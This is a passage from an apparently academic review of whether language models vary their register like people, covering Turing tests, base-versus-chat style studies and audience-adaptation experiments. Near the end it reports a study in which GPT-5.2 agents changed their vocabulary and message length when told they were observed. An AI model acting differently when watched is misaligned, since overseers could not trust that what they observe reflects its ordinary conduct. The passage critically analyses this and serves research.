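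The experiment compared one program that wrote both kinds of text with two separate groups of people, students and Wikipedia's editors, so no person in the sample is known to have changed register. House rules and repeated correction by many editors can also help make an article read like a typical encyclopedia entry, even if no single person planned it that way.

However, each editor presumably meant to inform readers, and a shared purpose can shape a shared text. A test of individual writers would probably also find a difference. Register had a large effect on grammar in Gracheva's corpus, although text messages and business memos differ more from each other than essays and encyclopedia articles do. The 2025 data do not show how much one person's grammar changes between an essay and an article, which is the figure needed for comparison with ChatGPT's. Grieve had already called for studies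 of register variation within individual authors' writing.

### How much a match can prove

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that a certain writer has communicative intent, and then checks whether the writer's style matches the register. Suppose also that the style would match with probability 0.9 if the writer had intent and 0.8 if not. These figures, like all the others in this example, are invented. After a match, the probability of intent is

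(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

and after a mismatch it is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 0.33.

The table repeats the calculation with other probabilities, always starting from 50 per cent.

| Chance of a match with intent | Chance of a match without intent | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
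| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 47% |

Register variation is good evidence of communicative intent only if a system with intent is much more likely to show it than a system without, as when the chances are 0.9 and 0.2. If both chances are 0.8, checking for variation is useless as a test of intent, however carefully it is done. An LLM that has learned from a vast amount of human writing will probably match many registers with or without intent, which makes the two chances closer.

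With 0.9 and 0.8, a mismatch changes the belief much more than a match does. This is a point in favour of Dentella and colleagues, because uniform style could then be better evidence against intent than varied style is for it. But this holds only if writers with intent nearly always match. For writers like the tourist, who might match only 30 per cent of the time, a mismatch barely changes the belief.

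The experiment produced roughly one mismatch and one partial match. If the two were independent and the partial match counted in full, the chances of 0.9 and 0.8 would lower the belief from 50 to 36 per cent. This modest shift falls far short of what the paper calls "proof" of a more mechanical use of language. Researchers cannot replace the invented chances with measured ones, because they would need some LLMs that they already knew to have communicative intent and others that they knew to lack it.

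### Stimulus-hacking and the Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine. If style can show whether a writer reads the situation, a model's success in this test seems to be evidence that it does. Dentella and colleagues discount that success as the product of "stimulus-hacking", a search through prompts for one that works.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of Turing tests. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they put the test online for anyone to play and tried many prompts. Judges explained their decisions mainly by linguistic style (35 per cent) and by social and emotional traits (27 per cent), so style mattered more than displays of intelligence. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen adapted the best prompt from the earlier test and registered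 their plan in advance. Each judge had a five-minute conversation with one partner.

Their third study, released in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, followed Turing's own design. The judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and tries to pick the human, so a program that judges cannot tell from a person will be picked half the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the results with and without a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular character with a particular way of talking. The table shows how often judges took each program for the human. ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

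| Test | Model | With a selected or persona prompt | Without a persona | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | GPT-4 | 49.7% | – | 22% |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4 | 54% | – | 22% |
| 2025, two partners | GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | 23% |
| 2025, two partners | Llama-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 23% |

In the tests with one partner, judges recognised real people as human 66 and 67 per cent of the time. In the 2025 test, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human more often than the real person beside it. The result also holds outside English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a preregistered test in Finland, predicted that judges would do better than chance, but in 36 games they were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

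The worry about prompts is serious. Kosch (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warns that researchers who use LLMs to analyse data can reword a prompt until the output suits their hypothesis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk in experiments on the models themselves, where researchers often refine prompts after seeing the outputs and so make it hard to tell a pilot from the real test.

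Reporting only the best of several results can greatly weaken the evidence for intent. In the favourable case of the invented figures, a style matches with probability 0.9 given intent and 0.2 without it, so a single match raises belief in intent from 50 to 82 per cent. But if a researcher tries ten prompts with independent results and reports only the best, a writer without intent will produce at least one match with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A writer with intent is almost certain to produce one, so the reported match raises the belief only to about 53 per cent.

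Jones and Bergen (2024) searched for a prompt in one study and measured its success in another, so a lucky run during the search cannot explain the 54 per cent. Because they selected the prompt, their claim is about GPT-4 with a good prompt, not GPT-4 with any prompt. One good prompt is still enough to show that a model *can* do something. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defends such searches by comparing them to plant breeding, which drew out useful traits long before anyone understood genes.

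Showing that a model *cannot* do something requires a wider search of possible prompts. Dentella and colleagues did not do one, which kept them from favouring a result but left most prompts untried. They also made the second set of prompts their main evidence after seeing how short the answers to the first were. By the strict standard they apply to others, this choice depended on the data, though they report both sets.

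Dentella and colleagues' other reply to the Turing tests is Lady Lovelace's Objection, that machines only carry out orders. In their view, the experimenters who asked GPT-4 for slang and spelling mistakes had already worked out what would sound human. The mathematician Ada Lovelace made the objection in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. Turing answered it in 1950, partly by saying that machines often surprised him.

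If a model uses slang because the prompt mentions slang, that isn't evidence that it judged slang would help. But this doesn't settle whether the model has intent, because people also act with intent when they follow instructions. An actor whose director says "improvise a bored teenager" still means to make the audience laugh. The model also had to fit its slang to questions that the prompt's writers hadn't foreseen.

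### Whether models should have to adapt unprompted

The 2025 results give the objection some support. GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73 per cent of conversations when prompted with a persona, and in 36 per cent without one. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be weaker in "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". That ability is close to Bell's audience design, since speakers adapt to their listeners without being given a list of features to include. It is therefore reasonable not to credit a model with features that its prompt named.

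People don't adapt their style without any information to go on, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to. A student knows that an examiner will read her essay, and a columnist knows his newspaper. Dentella and colleagues rightly didn't name the linguistic features being tested in their prompts, but they also didn't describe a reader. The only reader ChatGPT could have identified was whoever sent the request. A better prompt would describe the reader and the purpose without specifying the grammar.

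Practice also matters. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models largely matched people when given a few examples but did worse when given none. To make the comparison without examples fair, the researchers gave each person one question and no warm-up, which they admit is an artificial test. They also warn against ignoring the models' failures, because many other studies had found models insensitive to instructions.

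Help in a prompt does not necessarily explain all of a model's register variation, and its effect can be tested. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) had people and an LLM write about relationships, with or without an instruction to sound human. New readers then guessed whether a person or the LLM had written each text. The instruction made the LLM's texts more convincing but made no difference to the people's, presumably because they already sounded human. The LLM could evidently write in a more human style than it ordinarily did.

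In a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with the writers' ages, which were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Three models did no better than chance, or barely better, and they usually took the formal answer for an adult's. Lee then added one sentence reminding the models that writers may adapt their register to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. One model improved by 21 percentage points and another reached the maximum score, while the three weakest showed no detectable change.

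Three short texts are too few to rank models, and the task was to interpret style, not produce it. But if the hint had contained the whole solution, it should have helped the weak models too. Similarly, the persona prompt in the 2025 Turing test raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and Llama's by 18, and that difference must come from the models.

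## Chat models compared with the base models they are built from

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to answer people. If a human-like range of registers were a sign of communicative intent, this extra training should not narrow the range. Several teams have compared the two kinds of model and mostly found that, in English, the base model writes more like a person.

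### Continuing a human text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and television and film scripts. They cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first chunk to six LLMs, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the answers with the second chunk. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

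The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, each size in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The team had no access to a base version of GPT-4o, so they could directly compare a model before and after tuning only with Llama.

This test is easier in one respect than Dentella and colleagues' test, because the first chunk is a sample of the style and the model does not have to infer the style from a title. The tuned models were also asked to match the sample's style, tone and diction, while the base models received only the sample, as Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (2026).

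Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 of Biber's features. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often as people did, nominalisations 2.1 times and phrases joined by words like "and" 1.9 times, but it used passives that name no agent about half as often. These patterns make its style dense and noun-heavy, much like that of the ChatGPT essays.

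The tuned Llama models had the same stylistic tendencies, while the base Llama models used most features at close to human rates. The larger Llama models had broadly the same tendencies as the smaller ones, although larger models do better on other kinds of test.

The team also trained a classifier to identify, from the feature counts alone, whether a text came from a person or from one of the six models, and which one. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Most of its errors confused the two sizes of the same model. It mistook only 4.2 per cent of the LLM texts for human writing.

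Base models are therefore close to people but still distinguishable from them. Classifiers of this kind typically reached 93 to 98 per cent accuracy when choosing between people and a single model. A simpler method, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75 per cent on the base ones. Part of what distinguishes a base model from people must be how its features combine, since the rates of individual features look fairly normal.

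Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry", which appeared in 23 per cent of its texts, 155 times as often. Such words stand out in a news report, though not in a novel. The base models overused words for more mundane reasons. Llama 3 8B's high rate of "Deborah", for instance, comes largely from one document that repeats the name 308 times.

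Reinhart and colleagues attribute most of the difference to instruction tuning rather than to the texts used in the first stage of training. They cannot tell which part of the tuning is responsible, because the companies do not publish the details.

### A benchmark in English and Czech

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar test on 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared its continuations with the rest of the originals. They measured style by position on Biber's (1988) six dimensions instead of by separate features.

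People do not keep to a constant style either. In this corpus the second part of a human text scored on average 1.5 points lower on the main dimension than the first part, which puts it nearer the informational end. The benchmark therefore sets a model's errors against the changes that occur within human texts:

1. For each text, subtract the model's score on a dimension from the score of the real continuation. Average these differences over all the texts.
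2. For the same texts, subtract the score of the first human part from that of the second. Calculate the standard error of these differences, which measures how uncertain their average is.
3. Divide the average from step 1 by the standard error from step 2. Call the result *b*.
4. Combine the six values of *b* into one score, B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²).

In an invented example, a model misses by 3 points on one dimension, where the standard error is 0.5, so *b* is 3 / 0.5 = 6. If *b* is 8 on a second dimension and 0 on the other four, B is √(36 + 64) = 10, and a lower score is better.

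The base version of Llama 3.1 scored best in English, with an error comparable to the ordinary difference between two parts of a human text. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, also did very well. It is a useful case because OpenAI trained it before text from other LLMs had entered the training data, whereas newer base models may have learned some chatbot habits from such text. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which ended up with very similar scores on two dimensions.

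Milička and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, and found no systematic effect. The one striking exception was GPT-3.5 in its text-completion mode, which did very well at the higher temperature but came second to last at zero.

Base models did not have this advantage in Czech, where most of them could not write coherently and repeated fragments or went back to English. The best Czech score, by the tuned model Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, which hardly any model exceeded in English. A base model evidently needs a lot of text in a language before it can reproduce that language's registers.

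### Differences between genres

Rallapalli and colleagues asked how much a text's style depends on its genre and how much on its source. They analysed 467,985 texts from RAID, an existing collection for which models received only a type of text and a title. People and 11 LLMs, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, wrote the texts, which span eight genres, including recipes, poems, news and research abstracts.

Rallapalli and colleagues averaged the features for each of the 96 combinations of genre and source, then reduced the averages to two dimensions with principal component analysis. The averages grouped mainly by genre. For example, recipes from different sources tended to be more alike than recipes and abstracts from the same source. The team concludes that LLMs adapt their writing to the genre even without instructions to do so.

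This counts against any simple claim that chatbots have only one style. The test is coarse, though, because averages hide differences between individual texts, and because it is easier to keep recipes apart from poems than student essays from encyclopedia articles.

Within each genre, the chat models' texts tended to form separate groups, while the human texts often grouped with those of the base models. Nominalisations and other marks of dense prose were again more common in the models' texts than in human writing, especially in the chat models' texts. But contractions were also among the five most overused features, so not all of these texts were noun-heavy and formal. Model choice generally affected style more than the decoding strategy did, which is the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. GPT-2 and two other model families were partial exceptions.

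Chat models, then, do change register from one genre to another, but they take some of the same habits with them into each.

### How the style changes during training

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows OLMo 32B, an open model, through the several stages of tuning, using the versions its developers released from each stage. The researchers gave every version the openings of human short stories and measured the style of its continuations. The table shows their results for stories from *The New Yorker*. The first column of figures gives the distance between the model's styles and those of the human writers. The second shows how widely style varied from story to story, with human variation set at 1.

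| Version of the model | Distance from human style | Variation between stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After training on example answers | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After training on which answers people prefer | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model is closest to people, but this is partly misleading because its styles are so scattered that they overlap with almost everything people write. The earlier studies have a similar problem because they use average rates and scores, which let errors in opposite directions cancel out. A base model that wrote half its texts too formally and half too casually could match the human average. However, Milička and colleagues checked individual texts by davinci-002 and found them fairly regularly spread, without obvious outliers, so scatter is unlikely to fully explain its similarity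 to human writing.

Both the model and the prompt also change between the first and second rows of the table, since the base model received only the story and the later versions received an instruction as well. The versions in the second and third rows both received an instruction, and the distance still grew between them.

Li and colleagues also used stories from a writing workshop and from a website where anyone can publish. On the same measure of distance, human authors in the three collections differed by up to 0.61. The final version's continuations differed by at most 0.01, so its style was practically the same whether it was finishing a literary story or an amateur one.

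Experiments on other models support the same conclusion. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used software that detects AI text to compare human, base and tuned continuations of matched length. One detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5 per cent of the tuned models' texts and 9.2 per cent of the base models' texts. Detectors are presumably designed to catch chatbot text, which would exaggerate the gap. A measure that does not depend on detectors also showed a difference. In all five kinds of writing tested, the base models' texts shared longer stretches of wording with a large collection of human text than the tuned models' texts did.

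Tuning also affects punctuation. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 tuned models for essays and counted the em dashes per 1,000 words. Some prompts forbade markdown, the symbols used to format headings, bullet points and bold type. In a further experiment with four of the models, Freeburg added the sentence "Do not use em dashes."

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
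|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Freeburg theorizes that the em dash in LLM prose is a carryover from markdown. LLMs learn from web documents in which various kinds of dashes mark boundaries, and they keep using the em dash when formatting is banned because it is also ordinary punctuation. Tuning then strengthens or weakens this tendency.

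There is little evidence for the first half of this theory. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced none. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because a high rate can be attributed to tuning that strengthened the habit and a low rate to tuning that suppressed it. High rates also occur in human writing, with eight published essays ranging from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words. The differences between companies are better established. Two tuned Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used more than 10 per 1,000 words on the same topics.

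### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the continuation test on models released in the second half of 2026. Outsiders could test only the chat versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company makes its base versions public.

Newer chat models may write more like people than older ones do. *Beyond pass or fail*, a 2026 study of the Turing test, found that linguistic features distinguished GPT-4's replies from human ones with 98.3 per cent accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent, a significant drop. GPT-5's replies were closer to human length, which had been one of the main differences.

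The latest models still have recognisable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, the newest from October 2026, and asked five LLMs who had written each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. According to explanations from three of the LLMs, GPT texts contain hedged claims and many aphorisms, Claude texts are charitable to opposing views and end quietly, and Gemini texts are full of adjectives and clichés.

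*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) comes closest to a comparison of base and chat models that includes such recent ones. It examines features that make text hard to read, including rare pairs of words, stacked nouns such as "horror movie soundtrack generator", and verbs that normally need a living subject, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail". Fourteen models, including Opus 5.5, wrote essays on seven school assignments, and the team compared their essays with 2,934 highly graded student essays.

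Llama and OLMo, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions, were the models closest to the students in their use of rare word sequences and unusual verbs. OLMo's reasoning version, which has had more training in working through problems, wrote more like the leading commercial models. For these features, instruction tuning seems to matter less than reasoning training. Reinhart and colleagues counted mostly different features, so this does not contradict their findings.

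Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers to mathematics and coding problems but not clarity. If training also penalizes length, a model may learn to compress its writing. They tested this on a small model trained to turn structured data into English sentences. With a length penalty, the model came to prefer the shorter of two equivalent wordings, for example by leaving out an optional "that", and the preference spread to some constructions that were not in its training. This shows that such pressure can change grammar, but not that it did so in any commercial model. The trend can also reverse, as when Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on features linked to difficulty.

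### Whether tuning could reduce intent

If closeness to human register variation measured communicative intent, training a model to answer people would reduce its intent. The base version of Llama, which continues whatever text it receives, would have more intent than the chat version, which developers trained to answer questions. OLMo would lose intent when it learned from example answers, and lose more when it learned which answers people prefer.

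A base model's closeness to human style is hard to take as a sign of communicative intent, because its training to predict human text is enough to explain it. Given half of a podcast transcript, for example, a base model continues in the host's style even though nobody has asked it anything.

Accepting that tuning removes some of a model's intent would require a reason to think that base models have intent. Dentella and colleagues cannot consistently give one, because they deny that even ChatGPT has communicative needs.

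A better defence is that a continuation test is the wrong test, because a model given 500 words can copy their style without working out what the situation requires. Dentella and colleagues supplied no such sample. This defence is reasonable for the base models. However, it implies that a text can match a human register without any understanding of the situation, which was the main objection to using register as a proxy for intent. It also does not explain why the chat models did worse when given the same sample and explicitly asked to match it.

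The studies also measured different things. Dentella and colleagues compared ChatGPT's essays with its articles, whereas Reinhart and colleagues compared each model's texts with a person's. A model could differ from people in every register and still vary its style as much between registers as they do, and the genre results from RAID suggest that chat models do something like this. Reinhart's figures therefore show that tuning moves a model away from human style, but they don't by themselves show that it narrows the range of registers. The OLMo results are better evidence of narrowing, though only within fiction.

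### An assistant's own register

Perhaps a chat model writes differently than its base model because its situation is different. Registers depend on the participants and their purpose, and a chatbot always writes for a user who wants help with something. On this view, its dense, orderly prose is a distinct register, that of an assistant addressing a user. The model would then be adapting to the user, a reader the researchers overlooked, even though it seems not to adapt.

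Some evidence fits the idea that chat models share a register. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with a one-line instruction to continue the text, and again with a leaked copy of the long instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, which tell the model that it is ChatGPT. The long instructions shifted the style by a large and similar amount in every kind of text, leaving it closer to the style of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 with the short instruction. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the instructions. The tendency of chat models from different companies to group together in RAID also fits the idea of a shared register.

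But the reply doesn't fit these experiments, in which Reinhart and colleagues asked for 500 more words of a television script or a journal article in the same style. An assistant adapting to that request would write like the original. Putting "tapestry" into almost a quarter of the texts doesn't help fulfil it. The em dashes are a clearer case, because GPT-4.1 kept using them despite an instruction in the prompt to stop.

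The style is also odd for a conversation. Most of the models in the Czech team's English test moved texts towards the informational end of Biber's main dimension, away from conversation. People who consult an assistant may want densely packed information, which could partly explain the shift. But Clark and colleagues found that recent models favour constructions that readers find harder to process, and these do not obviously help anyone.

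Another difficulty is that models differ from one another. Rudnicka and Juzek gave six models from their 2026 group the same prompts, and the rate of contractions ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. They think "idiolect" is a better word than "style" for such habits, because a style is chosen for effect, while an idiolect grows out of a speaker's history and stays much the same from topic to topic. Much of what distinguishes any one chatbot from human writers therefore has little to do with its audience. The models may still share an underlying register, as human assistants can despite their personal habits.

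When an assistant's style suits its users, its developers may have adapted the style, rather than the model itself. Freeburg cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit users' preferences. In that case, people at OpenAI thought about the readers and changed the model. Similarly, a newscaster may read every bulletin in a house style that someone else chose with listeners in mind.

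Another problem with the reply is that, as it stands, it can explain both variation and uniformity in style. If a chat model's recipes differ from its abstracts, that would be explained as adapting to the genre, and if its literary fiction sounds like its amateur fiction, that would be explained as adapting to the user. To test the idea, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change the user. An assistant that adapts to the person it is addressing should explain a fever differently to a worried child and to a doctor.

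## Models told about a situation or an audience, with no sample to copy

In a continuation test, a model can copy the style of the human sample. A prompt that only describes the situation, such as "a woman who missed a court hearing writes to the judge", contains no sample to copy. To write a suitable letter, the model must already have learned which wording goes with which circumstances.

Nieth and colleagues call the first kind of test explicit register conditioning and the second implicit register conditioning. They think the first mostly tests what a model learned from its original training text. The second also depends on that text, since a model has nowhere else to learn how people write to judges. But it requires the model to work out a style from a description, which a continuation test does not.

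### Five registers and seven models

For a study released in May 2026, researchers gave implicit prompts to seven open, instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They built each prompt from information about one real human text, so the models wrote about the same range of situations as the people had. All the human texts predate the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers cut both human and model texts to about 400 words.

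| Register | Human texts | Information in the prompt | Models closest to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of recorded British speech | Speakers' ages, jobs and relationship; place, topics and activities | Qwen |
| Academic prose | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract | Apertus 70B |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | Apertus 70B |
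| Fiction | Stories from an online forum | The story idea another user had posted | Qwen |
| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary | Qwen |

Most of these "implicit" prompts state the register outright, as in "You are the author of a wikiHow article", so the model needs to know what such articles are like but doesn't have to work out what their readers need. The academic prompt also includes an abstract, which is a sample of sorts because it is academic prose. Only the conversation prompt describes the people involved in any detail.

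### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare a model's texts with human ones, Nieth and colleagues counted Biber's 67 features in each text and put the counts on a common scale. Each text then becomes a point in a space with 67 dimensions. The similarity of two texts *x* and *y* depends on the distance between their points:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and very different texts have a similarity close to 0. The constant σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the team set it from the median distance between texts. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines three averages of these similarities:

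MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

If the model's texts are distributed just like the human ones, a human text is on average as similar to a model's text as to another human text, and the result is zero.

MMD also detects errors in opposite directions, which cancel out in a comparison of average rates. In an invented case with a single feature and σ = 1, two human texts both score 0 and two model texts score −2 and 2, so both pairs average 0. The average similarity is 1 within the human pair, 0.50 within the model pair (the formula also compares each text with itself) and 0.135 between the pairs. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.23, whereas it would be 0 if the two pairs had identical scores.

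Two sets of human texts never match perfectly either. The team repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 from the same register and measured the distance between them. In every register, the range covering 95 per cent of these distances had an upper limit of about 0.0025.

### How far the models were from people

Every model exceeded that limit in every register, usually by a wide margin. The models ranked differently from one register to another, and larger models did not always do better. Qwen 3 8B came closer to human text than Llama 3.3 70B did in conversation, fiction and news, although it is about a ninth of the size. Relative to the human baseline, the models did much worse in conversation than in wikiHow articles.

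Nieth and colleagues also added up to three human examples of the register, on other subjects, to the prompt. The examples helped one small Llama model a lot in fiction and news but otherwise helped little, and no model reached the human range. If the models had mainly struggled to work out which style the situation called for, the examples should have helped more. Habits that chat models show in every task are a more likely cause of the gap. Nominalisations and clauses beginning with an "-ing" verb were again too frequent in nearly every combination of model and register.

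The wording of the prompt had less effect here than in the experiment by Dentella and colleagues. Nieth and colleagues wrote four more versions of the conversation prompt that differed in tone, phrasing and the order of the instructions. The distances changed somewhat, but the ranking of the models did not. All five versions described the same speakers in the same situation, so this does not show how the models respond to a change of situation.

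The models used too many nouns in conversation, fiction and instructions, where people use fairly few, and too few in academic prose, where people use a great many. These errors make the registers more alike. Nominalisations don't fit this pattern, because the models overused them in academic prose too. Nieth and colleagues measured how far each model was from people within each register, but not how far apart a model's own registers were. Their data would allow that second comparison, which Dentella and colleagues' argument needs.

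The distances may also exaggerate the models' failure, because nobody gave people the same prompts. The human conversations are transcripts of real talk, whereas the models were told to write a conversation. A playwright given the same task would also leave out most of the repetition and false starts of ordinary speech. But all the models also overused constructions like "the person to whom I spoke", which is harder to excuse in this way because few playwrights would put them into a chat between friends.

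### Textbooks that read like journal articles

*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts*, published in April 2026, compares journal articles with textbooks, two registers that differ more in their readers than in their subject matter. The study covers 100 texts by ChatGPT and 100 by people, in biology and history. ChatGPT reproduced the distinctive features of journal articles moderately well and those of textbooks less well. Its biology textbooks were the least successful. They were often as dense and technical as journal articles, whereas human authors simplify for students.

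This looks like a failure to consider the student, but it could equally be a failure to reproduce textbooks, which also differ from articles in purpose and in how they present new concepts. An experiment to separate the two has to keep the subject and task constant and change only the reader.

### Changing only the reader

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, came close to this. They asked models to rewrite expert answers to 98 scientific questions for five readers, from a college student to a senior researcher. They requested all five versions of an answer in a single prompt. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, and counted separate facts and characters. The table shows how often jargon increased from one reader to the next. "Thinking" is a setting that lets the model reason before it answers.

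| Model | College student to junior PhD student | Junior to senior PhD student | Senior PhD student to postdoc | Postdoc to senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 54% | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 57% | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 69% | 51% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 71% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 99% | 89% | 78% | 77% |

The models nearly always used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student, but they were poor at distinguishing between the more advanced readers. GPT-5.1 usually used *less* jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoc. Length increased far more reliably than jargon or the number of facts.

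Panigrahi and August stress that the models were inconsistent. Even the best model increased jargon at all four steps for only 46 per cent of the questions, and they call a similar figure for facts, 51 per cent, close to chance. That is too harsh, because if five versions had their levels of jargon in random order, the levels would rise at every step only once in 120 times, or 0.8 per cent. Even the worst result for jargon, GPT-5.1's 5 per cent, is well above that.

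It is also unclear whether the later steps call for any change. The prompt asked for a level of complexity that each reader "would understand", and a senior researcher would understand the postdoc's version. No people did the same task, so it is unknown whether a human writer would have written differently for these two readers. When the readers ranged from a child to an expert, Claude with thinking used more jargon at each of the four steps for 80 per cent of the questions.

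Other studies also report mixed results. *ELI-Why* (2025) reports that explanations for readers with different levels of education often differed little in complexity. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), models adjusted medical explanations to the patient's education, but the explanations were still more complex than public-health guidance recommends.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared how 30 people and GPT-4o revised summaries of Wikipedia articles. Thirteen of the people wrote for a children's television programme and the rest for busy managers. GPT-4o's summaries for the children averaged 77 on a scale of reading ease and the people's averaged 64, so GPT-4o simplified more. If a bigger shift meant more concern for the audience, GPT-4o would have cared more about the children than the people did. But many of the people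 merely cut sentences, and they had been told not to spend long on each summary. The description of the audience also included advice to avoid advanced words, so GPT-4o did not have to work out that children need simpler ones.

The size of a change is therefore less informative than whether it suits the particular reader. *Research Borderlands* (2025) tested this by asking five models to adapt the introductions of computer science papers for other research communities, such as education or computer vision. The vocabulary almost always moved towards that of the target community. Most other features changed in the same direction regardless of the target community, with introductions becoming shorter and harder to read. A model that makes the same change for every audience is not adapting to any of them, even if the change happens to suit one.

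### Debates among observed agents

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) used prompts to tell models different things about who was observing them. In each of 100 sessions, four agents running on GPT-5.2 debated whether AI has consciousness for ten rounds, with each agent writing one message per round. There were five conditions of 20 sessions each, which differed only in a notice about observers.

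The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much the ratio changed from the first round to the last, as a measure of how much the agents broadened their vocabulary.

| Notice to the agents | Change in type-token ratio | Standard deviation | Average message length in characters |
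|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating you | +24.9% | 5.4 | 1,205 |
| The same, with no observer named | +24.2% | 7.9 | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system is doing this, and no humans are | +22.2% | 9.3 | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you, and you are isolated | +20.6% | 7.7 | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your intended audience, but are not observing or evaluating you | +17.7% | 8.0 | 1,239 |

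The notices had a significant effect on vocabulary in an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the differences among sessions in the same condition (F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = .031). The effect on length was much clearer (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < .001). Agents with an intended audience wrote longer messages than agents in every other condition, but only by 31 to 41 characters, or about half a dozen words.

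Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that being evaluated makes the agents' vocabulary more varied, while having an audience makes their messages longer. The difference between watched and unwatched agents, 24.9 against 20.6 per cent, was not statistically significant, although the paper's title implies that the two differ. Only one of the ten pairs of conditions differed significantly in vocabulary (p = .034), and the agents in both of those conditions had been told about researchers, either as their evaluators or as their audience.

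### Problems with the measurements

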